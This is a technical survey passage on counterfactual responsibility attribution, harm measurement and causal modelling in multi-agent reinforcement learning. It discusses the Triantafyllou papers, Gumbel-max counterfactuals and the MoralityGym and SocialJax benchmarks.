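Blame for a poor expected return concerns policies in general. An inquiry into yesterday's hunger concerns particular actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, handle such cases by writing the whole process as a structural causal model, with four equations for each time step:

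- The state depends on the previous state and the previous joint action.
- The observations depend on the state.
- Each agent's information state, which is whatever it bases its decisions on, depends on its previous information state, its previous action and its new observation.
- Each agent's action depends on its information state.

Every equation also has its own noise variable. Once the noise is fixed, the model produces exactly one history.

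Suppose A reaches the store first and takes one of two apples. B sees that one is missing and leaves the other, but would have taken one had the store been full. C would have eaten only if both A and B had left the store alone. Under the simple counterfactual test, the smallest set of actions that passes is "A took and B left", which makes B's restraint part of the cause of C's hunger.

The 2022 definition divides this set into the cause and its contingencies. An action belongs to the cause only if the agent's information state would have been the same in the alternative history. Otherwise it is a contingency, a background condition for the comparison. A saw a full store in both histories, so its taking is the cause, while B's restraint is a contingency because B would have seen something different. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the same answer here but gives wrong answers in other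 cases. In the paper's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, although the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

An agent's degree of responsibility can be defined as m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. This rule comes from Chockler and Halpern. If several causes give an agent different values, the highest one applies. If A and B take at the same time, both actions belong to the cause and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

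The rule lets an agent reduce its responsibility by having a worse backup plan. If A is alone and takes in the morning, its degree is 1. If A would otherwise have taken in the afternoon, a second action enters the contingency and the degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k. They also average over all the causes an agent takes part in, with weights the designer chooses.

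They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, looking for the plays that had kept one team from winning. With six cards per player, each team plays 12 cards. In at least half of the 50 games, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted two or more of these 12 plays as causes instead of contingencies, and the simple test miscounted three or more. Across all game sizes, correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the method. In a five-card game with 19 combinations of cause and alternative, most of the responsibility also moved from one player to the other as the weighting took in more detail.

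The authors found these causes by trying every combination of changed actions, which soon becomes impossible. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, replace this with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have scored well:

1. Choose a time step, an agent and a different action for it.
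2. Either stop and replay the game with the changes made so far, or add another change at a later point.
3. If the changes reverse the result, record them and discard every larger set that contains them, since a cause must be minimal.
4. Score the set by the degree of responsibility it gives each agent, and let the scores guide the next search.

On the card game Euchre with ten cards each, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. Both figures apply when the noise behind the game is known. When the noise had to be inferred from the play, the largest error in any agent's degree was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of runs. An error of 0.25 is big on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computing cannot remove it if the noise can't be determined from the record of the game.

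### Effects that pass through other agents

Sometimes an action matters mainly because of how others respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved a patient only because the clinician would have rejected it. The paper compares three worlds to isolate the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents.

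Suppose the store holds three apples. A takes one, B sees this and takes another, and C, who needs two, goes hungry. If A had taken none, B would have taken none either.

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's action changed | Leaves | Leaves | Eats |
| What happened | Takes | Takes | Goes hungry |
| A acts as it did, B as in the first world | Takes | Leaves | Eats |

The effect through B is the difference between the last two worlds, which is 1 if eating counts as 1. The hospital analysis covered patients who died and changes to the AI's recommendations that would have given them at least an 80% chance of survival. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly often (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), almost 40% of these changes had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The effect was correctly zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

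One would like to add the effect through other agents to the direct effect and get the total. At the three-apple store this fails. If A had left its apple and B had still taken one, C would also have eaten, so the direct effect is 1, the effect through B is 1, and the total is 1 as well. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does add up:

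total effect = effect through agents − reverse direct effect.

The reverse direct effect is the change in outcome when everyone acts as in the first world but A's original action still affects the state. Here it is 0 because C eats either way, so under this formula the whole effect is attributed to B's response. A symmetric formula that starts from the direct effect is equally correct, but under it none of the effect would be attributed to B's response. When either change alone would have been enough to produce the outcome, the split depends on which formula the analyst picks.

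The Shapley value then divides the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. In a test on 8,728 changed actions from 600 failed treatments, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it.

### Ability, knowledge and intention

Causing an outcome is not enough for blame, which also depends on what an agent could have done, what it knew and what it was trying to do. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build ability into the Shapley value. Two cars approach an icy junction, and neither brakes. Had they tried, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, the authors compute the probability of a crash if that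 group behaves as it did and everyone else does their best to prevent it:

| Cars that behave as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car bears more because it was better able to stop. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked. Mu and Najib also give a method for computing Nash equilibria among agents that weigh their reward against their responsibility.

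Agents whose actions and effects were identical can still differ in responsibility if they knew different things. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define blameworthiness and intention in terms of causal models, and as Triantafyllou and colleagues describe their account, both depend on what the agent believes. If A thinks that B takes on half of all days, A expects its own taking to raise the chance of C's hunger from 50% to 100%. If A is certain that B will take, A expects its own taking to make no difference. Beliefs alone are a poor standard because an agent could escape blame by staying ignorant, so methods of this kind may also account for what an agent should have foreseen.

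In one failed treatment in the hospital example, a different decision by the clinician would have saved the patient with probability 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 54.4% of this effect to the patient's condition and the rest to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's responses, the clinician's share of the blame falls from 100% to 73.5%.

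Determining A's intention requires another comparison, which is whether A would still have taken the apple if taking it could not affect C. An agent that simply wants apples would have, while an agent rewarded for driving C away would not, even though both leave C equally hungry in the actual case.

An agent can also deliberately create an exception to a norm. If a norm forbids agent A from taking apples from the store when it has enough, A can throw its apples away and then take more. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and has the learner distinguish exceptions it caused itself from those with outside causes, such as a bird eating A's apples.

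### From attribution to training

Designers have mostly used counterfactual comparisons in training to help teams learn faster, with no ethical aim. In a well-known method by Foerster and colleagues, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, each agent learns from

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | s) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

the value of the joint action minus its average value if agent i had drawn its action afresh and the others had acted as they did. This solves the problem of the three robots lifting an apple. The robot whose effort was useless gets a signal of 0, because the apple would have gone up without it.

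Comparing an agent's reward with its average reward under its current policy, holding the other agents' actions fixed, fails when harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose C goes hungry if either A or B takes from the store, both then receive a reward of −1, and A takes half the time. When B leaves the store alone, A's learning signal is −0.5 for taking and +0.5 for leaving. When B takes, A's signal is 0 for either action, so if B always takes, A never learns to stop taking.

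Jaques and colleagues (2019) instead reward agents for causal influence on one another's actions, to encourage coordination. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a similar score for cars merging onto a motorway. The score uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart two probability distributions over car j's actions are, one given car k's actual action and the other averaged over all of k's possible actions.

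Influence of this kind is not harm. Suppose B takes with probability 0.9 after seeing A take and 0.1 after seeing A leave the store alone. The average is 0.5, and A's influence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

in both cases. A gets the same score for leading B to take as for leading B to hold back. And if B ignores A altogether, A can starve C with an influence of zero.

Teng and colleagues therefore also measure contribution and responsibility separately. A car's contribution combines its influence with its effect on the team's results. Its responsibility is how much its action raises the risk of the worst outcomes compared with a safe reference policy, much as expected harm is measured against a default action. Cars with more responsibility must reduce their risk more, within the limits of what each can do. In dense traffic, the whole system had a 66% higher success rate and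 a 56% lower crash rate than the best competing method on each measure, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the responsibility measure.

Other methods build responsibility into the penalty. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) lets each of N agents learn from its own reward signal minus N · λ · ρᵢ times the signal for a shared cost, where λ is the base weight on the cost and ρᵢ is agent i's share of responsibility. With equal shares of 1/N, every agent's weight is λ. If two agents have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, their weights are 1.5λ and 0.5λ. The method learns the shares during training, so they represent who should bear the burden of a limit, which may differ from who caused the violation. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales penalties by a responsibility score and argues that a bad equilibrium won't last once the penalty makes it strictly worse for the agents. This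 only works if the score is above zero in the bad equilibrium. In the store example, the Shapley value meets that condition, but the simple counterfactual test does not.

Even a good responsibility score can teach agents to let others act first. Suppose A takes one of two apples in the morning, and B sees that it is gone and takes the other in the afternoon, as B would have done anyway. B would have seen a full store if A had held back, so under the 2022 definition B's taking is only a contingency. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and B's is 0, whereas taking simultaneously would have given them 1/2 each. The definition is meant for inquiries after the event, but an agent trained on it would learn to wait until another agent had taken an apple. Mu and Najib's measure partly fixes this, because it gives B 1/2 if B's policy is to take an apple regardless of what A does. If B takes one only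 after A has, B's share is 0 under their measure too.

Waiting is worse when somebody needs to act. Suppose the store's roof leaks, and A or B could mend it. A repair succeeds four times in five, and a success is worth 1 to each of them. A failed repair ruins C's food, and the repairer pays a fine of 10. If the default action is to do nothing, nobody is fined for the leak. Attempting the repair is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, leaving it to the other agent is worth 0.8 if the other attempts it, and both doing nothing is worth 0, so neither mends the roof. With a fine of 2, attempting the repair is worth 0.4, which is better than the 0 they get if neither tries, but each agent would still rather the other did it.

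Experiments in *RLVP* (2026) show a simpler form of this problem. When agents learned from a penalty with no reward for the result, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to stop acting. *RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and pairing each penalty with a credit for doing what is required. At the leaking store, a credit of more than 2 for attempting the repair would outweigh the expected fine.

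## Where the causal model comes from

Every measure of harm and responsibility in the last two sections requires an existing causal model. The model of the two-apple store needed only three short equations. For a more complex world, a designer can write the equations by hand, use the simulator in which the agents train, or have the agents learn a model from data. Wherever the model comes from, even perfect experiments usually cannot determine what would have happened in a particular case.

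### Two models that agree on every experiment

One can estimate the effect of an intervention by trying an action many times and counting the results. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if an agent had acted differently on a past occasion, which nobody can repeat. The computer scientist Judea Pearl placed such questions in a causal hierarchy, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Agents that learn by trial and error gather information about interventions, because they choose their own actions, but none about counterfactuals.

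Consider again A's choice between doing nothing, in which case C eats on 50% of days, and sending C to a neighbour, in which case C eats on 80%. The expected harm of 0.1 for sending assumed that the neighbour's luck and the store's are independent. The two patterns from the example of the east and west neighbours fit the same percentages:

| When the neighbour has no food | C eats at home | C eats if sent | C eats if sent but not at home | C eats at home but not if sent |
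|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on days when the store is empty | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Only on days when the store has enough | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Suppose A sent C away yesterday and C went hungry. Under the first model, C would have gone hungry at home too, so A did no harm. Under the second, C would have eaten, so A harmed C. An experimenter who tossed a coin every morning to decide whether to send C away would get the same percentages from both models, however long the experiment ran. Checking the store while C is away would show which model is right in this case, but no similar check can show how a patient who took one drug would have fared otherwise.

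*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that infinitely many sets of equations usually produce the same interventional probabilities. A modeller can pick any of them to predict interventions, but each choice carries its own counterfactual assumptions.

### Assumptions that settle the question

The best-known extra assumption is monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an action that raises C's chance of eating never makes C go hungry on a day when C would otherwise have eaten. This assumption selects the first row of the table. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes such assumptions as plausible but untestable.

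For a yes-or-no outcome, monotonicity also means that the averages determine the harm. An action that helps on average has zero harm, and one that hurts on average has harm equal to the drop in the average. A designer who assumes monotonicity everywhere therefore learns nothing about harm beyond what the averages already show. It is better to assume it only where the mechanism supports it. If A shares apples, C still has whatever is in the store, so sharing cannot leave C worse off, but no similar argument applies to sending C away.

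*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) makes the same trade-off explicit for software that narrows an expert's options. A monotonicity assumption about individual cases makes the harm computable, while a weaker assumption gives only a range for it. No experiment can verify the monotonicity assumption, and the paper recommends caution in high-stakes uses.

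Without any assumptions, the experiment limits the harm of sending C to between 0 and 0.2, because the neighbour lacks food on only 20% of days. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model could use the upper limit in place of the harm, which guarantees that it is at least as harm-averse as the designer wanted. But sharing also feeds C on 80% of days, so the percentages alone give sharing an upper limit of 0.2 too. The agent again has no reason to prefer sharing, which measuring harm was meant to give it.

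Records of what people chose freely can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose A, left to itself, sends C away on half of all days. C never eats on the days it stays at home, and it eats on 60% of the days it is away. The experiment showed that C would eat at home on half of all days. Since C never eats on the days A leaves it at home, that half must be exactly the days when A sends it away. C goes hungry on 40% of those days, so A's choice harms it on 20% of all days. A evidently knows what is in the store and sends C away when it could have eaten at home. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) discusses a medical example in which adding such records to an experiment raised the lower limit on the probability of harm from 0 to 0.21.

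### Models written by a designer

A designer who writes the model can use knowledge of mechanisms that no data set contains, such as the fact that sharing leaves the store untouched. But the model will be wrong if the designer leaves out something that matters. Suppose the trees bear little in a drought, so A takes from the store more often and whoever fills the store brings fewer apples. A designer who leaves out the drought will see C go hungry mostly on days when A takes from the store, and will blame A for some hunger that the drought would have caused anyway.

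Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius reviewed the field in *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and found no work that combined graphical causal models with multi-agent reinforcement learning. They proposed using an older formalism, the multi-agent causal model, as a wrapper for the usual games. Each agent has its own model, which consists of the variables it can access, a causal graph over them, their joint probability distribution, and a list of the variables it shares with each other agent. In their example, four road junctions each control their own traffic lights. Neighbouring junctions share observations of the traffic between them, and junctions that aren't neighbours share nothing.

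At the store, A's and B's models might each contain the agent's own action and a shared variable, the number of apples left. Neither model would then include C's hunger, since A and B never see C. The designer would have to add it, even though neither agent needs it to gather apples.

Grimbly and colleagues also suggested treating some of the unexplained noise in an agent's observations as the unknown policies of its neighbours, and rewarding agents for actions that reveal causal structure. Their review contains no experiments.

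### What a simulator leaves undecided

A simulator already has equations for everything that happens in it. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one replays the episode with the same random numbers and changes that action. This gives wrong answers if all events draw from a single stream of random numbers. Suppose the program uses one number to decide whether A finds apples and the next to decide whether the neighbour has food. If A doesn't look for apples in the replay, the program uses A's number for the neighbour, and the outcome for C may change only because the random numbers shifted. Giving every event its own stream fixes this.

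A subtler choice is the order in which a program lists the possible next states, as an example from Oberst and Sontag shows. The program has four possible next states. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. The actual action gives states 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative action gives them 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The program reached state 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the list runs 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to state 3. If it runs 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative would have led to state 4. Both orders give each state the same probability under each action, but if C eats in state 3 and goes hungry in state 4, the verdict depends on which order was used.

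Oberst and Sontag rule out some of these accidents with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of state i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If state i occurred, the alternative can lead to a different state j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

State 3 fails this test because the alternative makes it less likely, while state 2 is as likely as before. The Gumbel-max model is one that satisfies the condition. It selects the state with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where each gⱼ is a separate random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps values of g that fit what happened and replaces p with p′. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how to write every equation of their multi-agent model in this form.

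The Gumbel-max model is only one of many causal models that fit the same data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all compatible models. In one small example, a transition with an ordinary probability of 0.6 has a counterfactual probability anywhere from 0 to 1, so the data don't narrow it down at all. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Assuming both counterfactual stability and the paper's version of monotonicity, under which a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely, gives exactly 0.6.

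The assumptions usually achieve much less. In a predictable grid world, they reduced the average gap between the limits from 0.10 to 0.08, and in a much noisier one from 0.65 to 0.55. Lally and colleagues also chose policies that do best in the worst compatible model. In the noisy grid, these policies had an average worst-case return of −81, compared with −230 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. They were bound to score higher because they were chosen by this measure, but the size of the gap suggests how much can depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

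The transition probabilities are usually estimates too. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) account for this second source of error in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. In one test with 10,000 recorded paths, the estimated range for a policy's average counterfactual return was 183 to 398. With a million paths it was 241 to 389, and with the exact probabilities it was 249 to 387. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the unknown causal model, and no amount of data would remove that part.

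The 2026 method also finds the fewest action changes that would have led to a better result in every compatible model, which is close to identifying the actions that caused the failure. In a grid world with a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most paths, but reaching the goal on most paths took two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so investigators who relied on it could identify too few actions as causes. Both papers study a single agent.

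### Learning a model while others act

Data that agents collect passively may not determine the effects of interventions. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The simulated doctors could see each patient's glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes, and both affected the outcome. The researchers hid these two variables, learned a model from the remaining records and trained a new treatment policy on it. The new policy scored higher than the doctors' on standard estimates but was actually worse.

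Counterfactuals helped expose the error. About 10% of patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these patients' counterfactual histories, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor reading the chart could spot this even though the counterfactual was wrong.

With several agents, the hidden common cause is often what the others intend. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, when the real reason is that the light has turned green. To address this, they have each demonstrating agent pick a random action with probability σ and follow its expert policy with probability 1 − σ. They then learn how the next state depends on all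 the agents' actions together. To calculate the effect of one agent's action, they average over what the others might do, weighted by the others' current policies. This keeps the rules of the world separate from the other agents' policies. If agent B changes its policy, only the weights change and what agent A has learned about the world remains valid, but the calculation still requires B's current policy as an input.

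Under the paper's error bound, the number of episodes this randomisation needs grows as 1/σⁿ for n agents, because some combinations appear only when every agent deviates at once. With σ at 0.5, ten agents need 256 times as many episodes as two. The randomisation can also do harm. If A and B would otherwise always leave the two-apple store alone, a σ of 0.5 makes each of them take from it on a quarter of days, and C goes hungry on 44% of days during data collection. Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform randomisation outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

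In three coordination tasks, more randomness produced more accurate causal graphs and reduced prediction errors under unfamiliar policies by up to a factor of 100. The method tests which earlier variables predict which later ones and weights a neural network's inputs accordingly. Across 1,240 trained models, a network without a graph predicted equally well from the same data when agents could see the whole state. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph led to worse predictions than using no graph.

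Leaving raw laser-sensor readings out of the variables cut the error by a factor of up to 157. But the method learns only the effects of interventions, so even at its best it couldn't tell the two rows of the neighbour table apart.

### Building the model into the agents

Other designs use a learned causal model to choose actions. In *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025), each agent works separately:

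1. It acts at random and records its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A standard algorithm turns these records into a causal graph of what affects the agent's reward.
3. Before each later action, the agent uses the graph to predict the reward from every action it could take.
4. A filter removes the actions that score in the lowest quarter. If any score in the highest quarter, it keeps only those.

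Briglia and colleagues added this filter to three learning algorithms. It improved independent learners in a navigation task but made them worse at flocking and at passing one another in a narrow corridor. The other two algorithms, which are more cooperative, improved at both flocking and passing. The researchers suspect that most failures arose because each agent learned its graph alone while the others' behaviour was affecting its data. They could not check the graphs without the true model. Briglia (2026), in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that separate models help when agents need to cooperate only a little, and that closer cooperation requires models of how agents influence one another. For agents built from language models, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) gives some agents the true causal structure as a control,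 which separates errors in discovering the structure from the value of having it.

How ethical this kind of filter is depends on which variable it predicts. At the store, taking an apple always earns A more, so a filter using a perfectly accurate graph of A's reward would remove "leave the store alone". To protect C, the graph would have to predict C's hunger.

Causal representation learning tries to find the variables themselves from raw data such as images. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that keep the features with a stable influence on rewards and later states and discard the rest, such as textures and lighting. Wang (2025), in *Causal-Inspired Multi-Agent Decision-Making via Graph Reinforcement Learning*, feeds features of this kind into a network that controls interacting vehicles. This criterion helps an agent perform its task in new surroundings,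 but it could discard morally important facts. C's hunger affects neither gatherer's reward, and the store starts each day with two apples whether or not C ate. The method is therefore not trained to represent C's hunger unless the designer includes C's condition among the things to predict.

Capable agents may already contain a suitable model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that solves its task robustly as conditions change must have learned a causal model of what generates its data. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals. However, such an agent can succeed without knowing how variables that change at the same moment affect each other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability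 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, although the models recovered from random agents are less accurate. Even exact transition probabilities are not enough to determine who was harmed.

One design makes the link between causality and ethics explicit. In 2021, Ho and Wang proposed joining "ethical causality" with successor representations in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning. A successor representation predicts which states will follow. In its standard form, M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ starting from s, and the value of s is

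V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′),

where r(s′) is the reward in state s′. This is convenient for ethical rewards, because a designer can change the penalty for C's hunger and recalculate the value of the agents' current behaviour without new training. Suppose A and B each take on half of all days, independently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of hungry days is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so a penalty of 2 per hungry day lowers the value by 15. But M depends on everyone's policies. If B starts taking every day, the number rises to 10, and A's predictions are wrong until it learns them again.

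## Test environments, measures and what agents scored

Researchers who invent a way of making agents ethical usually invent a test for it too. One team sends a merchant through a forest where it may not cut wood, another replays card games, and a third keeps simulated cars from crashing. Vishwanath and colleagues systematically reviewed studies published before January 2024 and found that very few teams shared a test setting. Teams also generally compared their method with agents that had no ethics rather than with a rival ethical method, which can show that a method has some effect but not which method works best.

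The review gives the number of studies as 62 in its introduction and 48 in its selection diagram. Its tables cite 50 different works, so the correct number is close to 48. Only one family of tests had become established: sharing resources among several agents, where success means that the community can support all its members. Seven works used it, in settings that ranged from foraging games to distributing water among communities. The Ethical Gathering Game is a test of this kind. Ten works used navigation tasks with conflicting goals, but four of those came from one team, whose agents have to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at one another. The reviewers found it hard to see what made many of the other tests specifically ethical. In one, an agent learned to play Tetris while respecting people's preferences about where the colours should go.

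### MoralityGym and its ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that any team can use, made up of small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The agent can walk, pull levers that switch the tracks, and push people, animals or robots. It earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. The 98 problems vary the number and kind of potential victims across 11 track layouts.

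The score for ethics is separate from this reward. Each norm in MoralityGym has four parts:

- A signature, which names the conduct or outcome in question, such as "the agent harms someone by pushing them".
- An adherence function ρ, which measures from 0 to 1 how far a policy π shows that pattern.
- A force, which is the norm's rank.
- A modality, which is either "prescribed" or "prohibited".

A policy's score on norm i, Mᵢ(π), is ρ(π) if the norm prescribes the pattern and 1 − ρ(π) if it prohibits it. A Morality Chain lists k norms from the highest force to the lowest, and the overall score is a weighted average:

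M(π) = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(π) / Σ wᵢ.

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weights above it follow from the ones below:

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + w_k + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the lower weight is 1 and the higher one is (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm then adds 2 to the weighted sum, more than the lower norm could ever add. This approximates lexicographic priority, though not for very rare lapses. Pushing someone once in a thousand episodes costs 0.2, which a gain on the lower norm can outweigh.

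In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills the bystander and saves the five. One norm prohibits personal harm, meaning harm by pushing. The other prohibits deaths, which count as a fraction of five. The weights of 200 and 1 give these scores:

| What the agent does | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
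|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flips the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The order of the norms determines whether pushing is the best action or the worst. But when avoiding personal harm ranks first, flipping the switch saves two lives and raises the score by only 0.002. Longer chains have the same problem, because the top norm accounts for at least 99% of the score however many norms there are. A third norm on top, for example, would have a weight of (200 + 1 + 1)/0.01 = 20,200.

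### Why a random agent scored 0.955

Rosen and colleagues trained agents with four methods and compared them with a policy that picks actions at random. Plain PPO learned from the task reward alone. Shaped PPO learned from the task reward minus 50 times a moral cost, which amounts to an ethical weight of 50 chosen by hand. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the single-agent relatives of MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, tried to keep the moral cost at zero. These are some of the scores:

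| Scenario | Top norm | Shaped PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Plain PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch | Depends on the variant | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice | Avoid personal harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |
| Switch7, a layout with levers only | Minimise harm | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

Shaped PPO came first in all 14 combinations of scenario and chain that the paper reports. The random policy beat plain PPO in 12 of them and PPO-Lagrangian in 13. It also beat CPO in the self-sacrifice scenario, 0.955 to 0.849.

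The random agent scored 0.955 without learning anything about ethics. In every variant of that scenario, the top norm under this chain is to avoid harming someone by pushing them, and an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone into a trolley's path. The top norm makes up at least 99% of the score, so the random agent broke it in only about 4% or 5% of episodes. An agent that stood still throughout would never break it and would score at least 0.99, regardless of who died on the tracks. Plain PPO probably did so badly because the agent receives a penalty of 100 if it is hit, and pushing somebody in front of the trolley can save it.

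A high morality score can therefore reflect inactivity as well as good conduct. The score doesn't measure whether the agent reached its goal, and the software reports the task return separately. A designer needs both numbers, and the scores of a random agent and a motionless one for comparison.

For norms about particular events, such as pushing, the moral cost used in training counts only the first violation in an episode, so a second push adds no cost under that norm. Rosen and colleagues also point out that a strict ranking can't represent dilemmas between equally important norms, and they leave norms about responsibility and counterfactuals for later work. Only one agent learns in MoralityGym. The trolleys follow fixed tracks and the people on them don't act, so the scores don't measure how agents behave when others are learning too.

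### Social dilemmas with several learners

Tests with several learners usually come from research on cooperation. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but an individual sometimes does better by defecting. The incentive to defect is called fear when few others cooperate and greed when many do.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, provide nine environments of this kind. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples regrow only if agents leave some on the trees. The researchers trained agents that share rewards to different degrees. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, another agent's apple counts half as much as the agent's own. At 0, agents are selfish, and at 1 they all pursue the same total. The group's average returns were:

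| Environment | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Selfish agents did worst in every environment, but the best ratio of self-interest to sharing varied. In Harvest, agents did better the more they shared, so a test there alone would have suggested that more sharing is always better. In Clean Up, however, agents that shared everything earned little more than half as much as agents that kept some self-interest. Guo and colleagues think full sharing makes it harder for agents to learn which of their own actions helped.

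Each environment also has a count of a cooperative behaviour, because return alone can't show how agents earned it. These counts can also mislead. In Clean Up, agents at the best ratio cleaned about as much of the river as agents that shared everything (107 tiles against 110), yet earned almost twice the return. In Harvest, the count is the number of apples left on the map. Agents trained to be altruistic left the most apples, about 38, but earned only 255, while agents that shared everything left about 24 and earned 420.

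The altruists' reward explains this. Each one learned from

rᵢ − w · | 90° − arctan(r̄ / rᵢ) |,

where rᵢ is its own reward, r̄ is the others' average and w sets the strength of the penalty. The angle reaches 90° only when the others earn something and the agent earns nothing. Every agent therefore had a reason to leave apples for the rest, and many apples went uneaten.

### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

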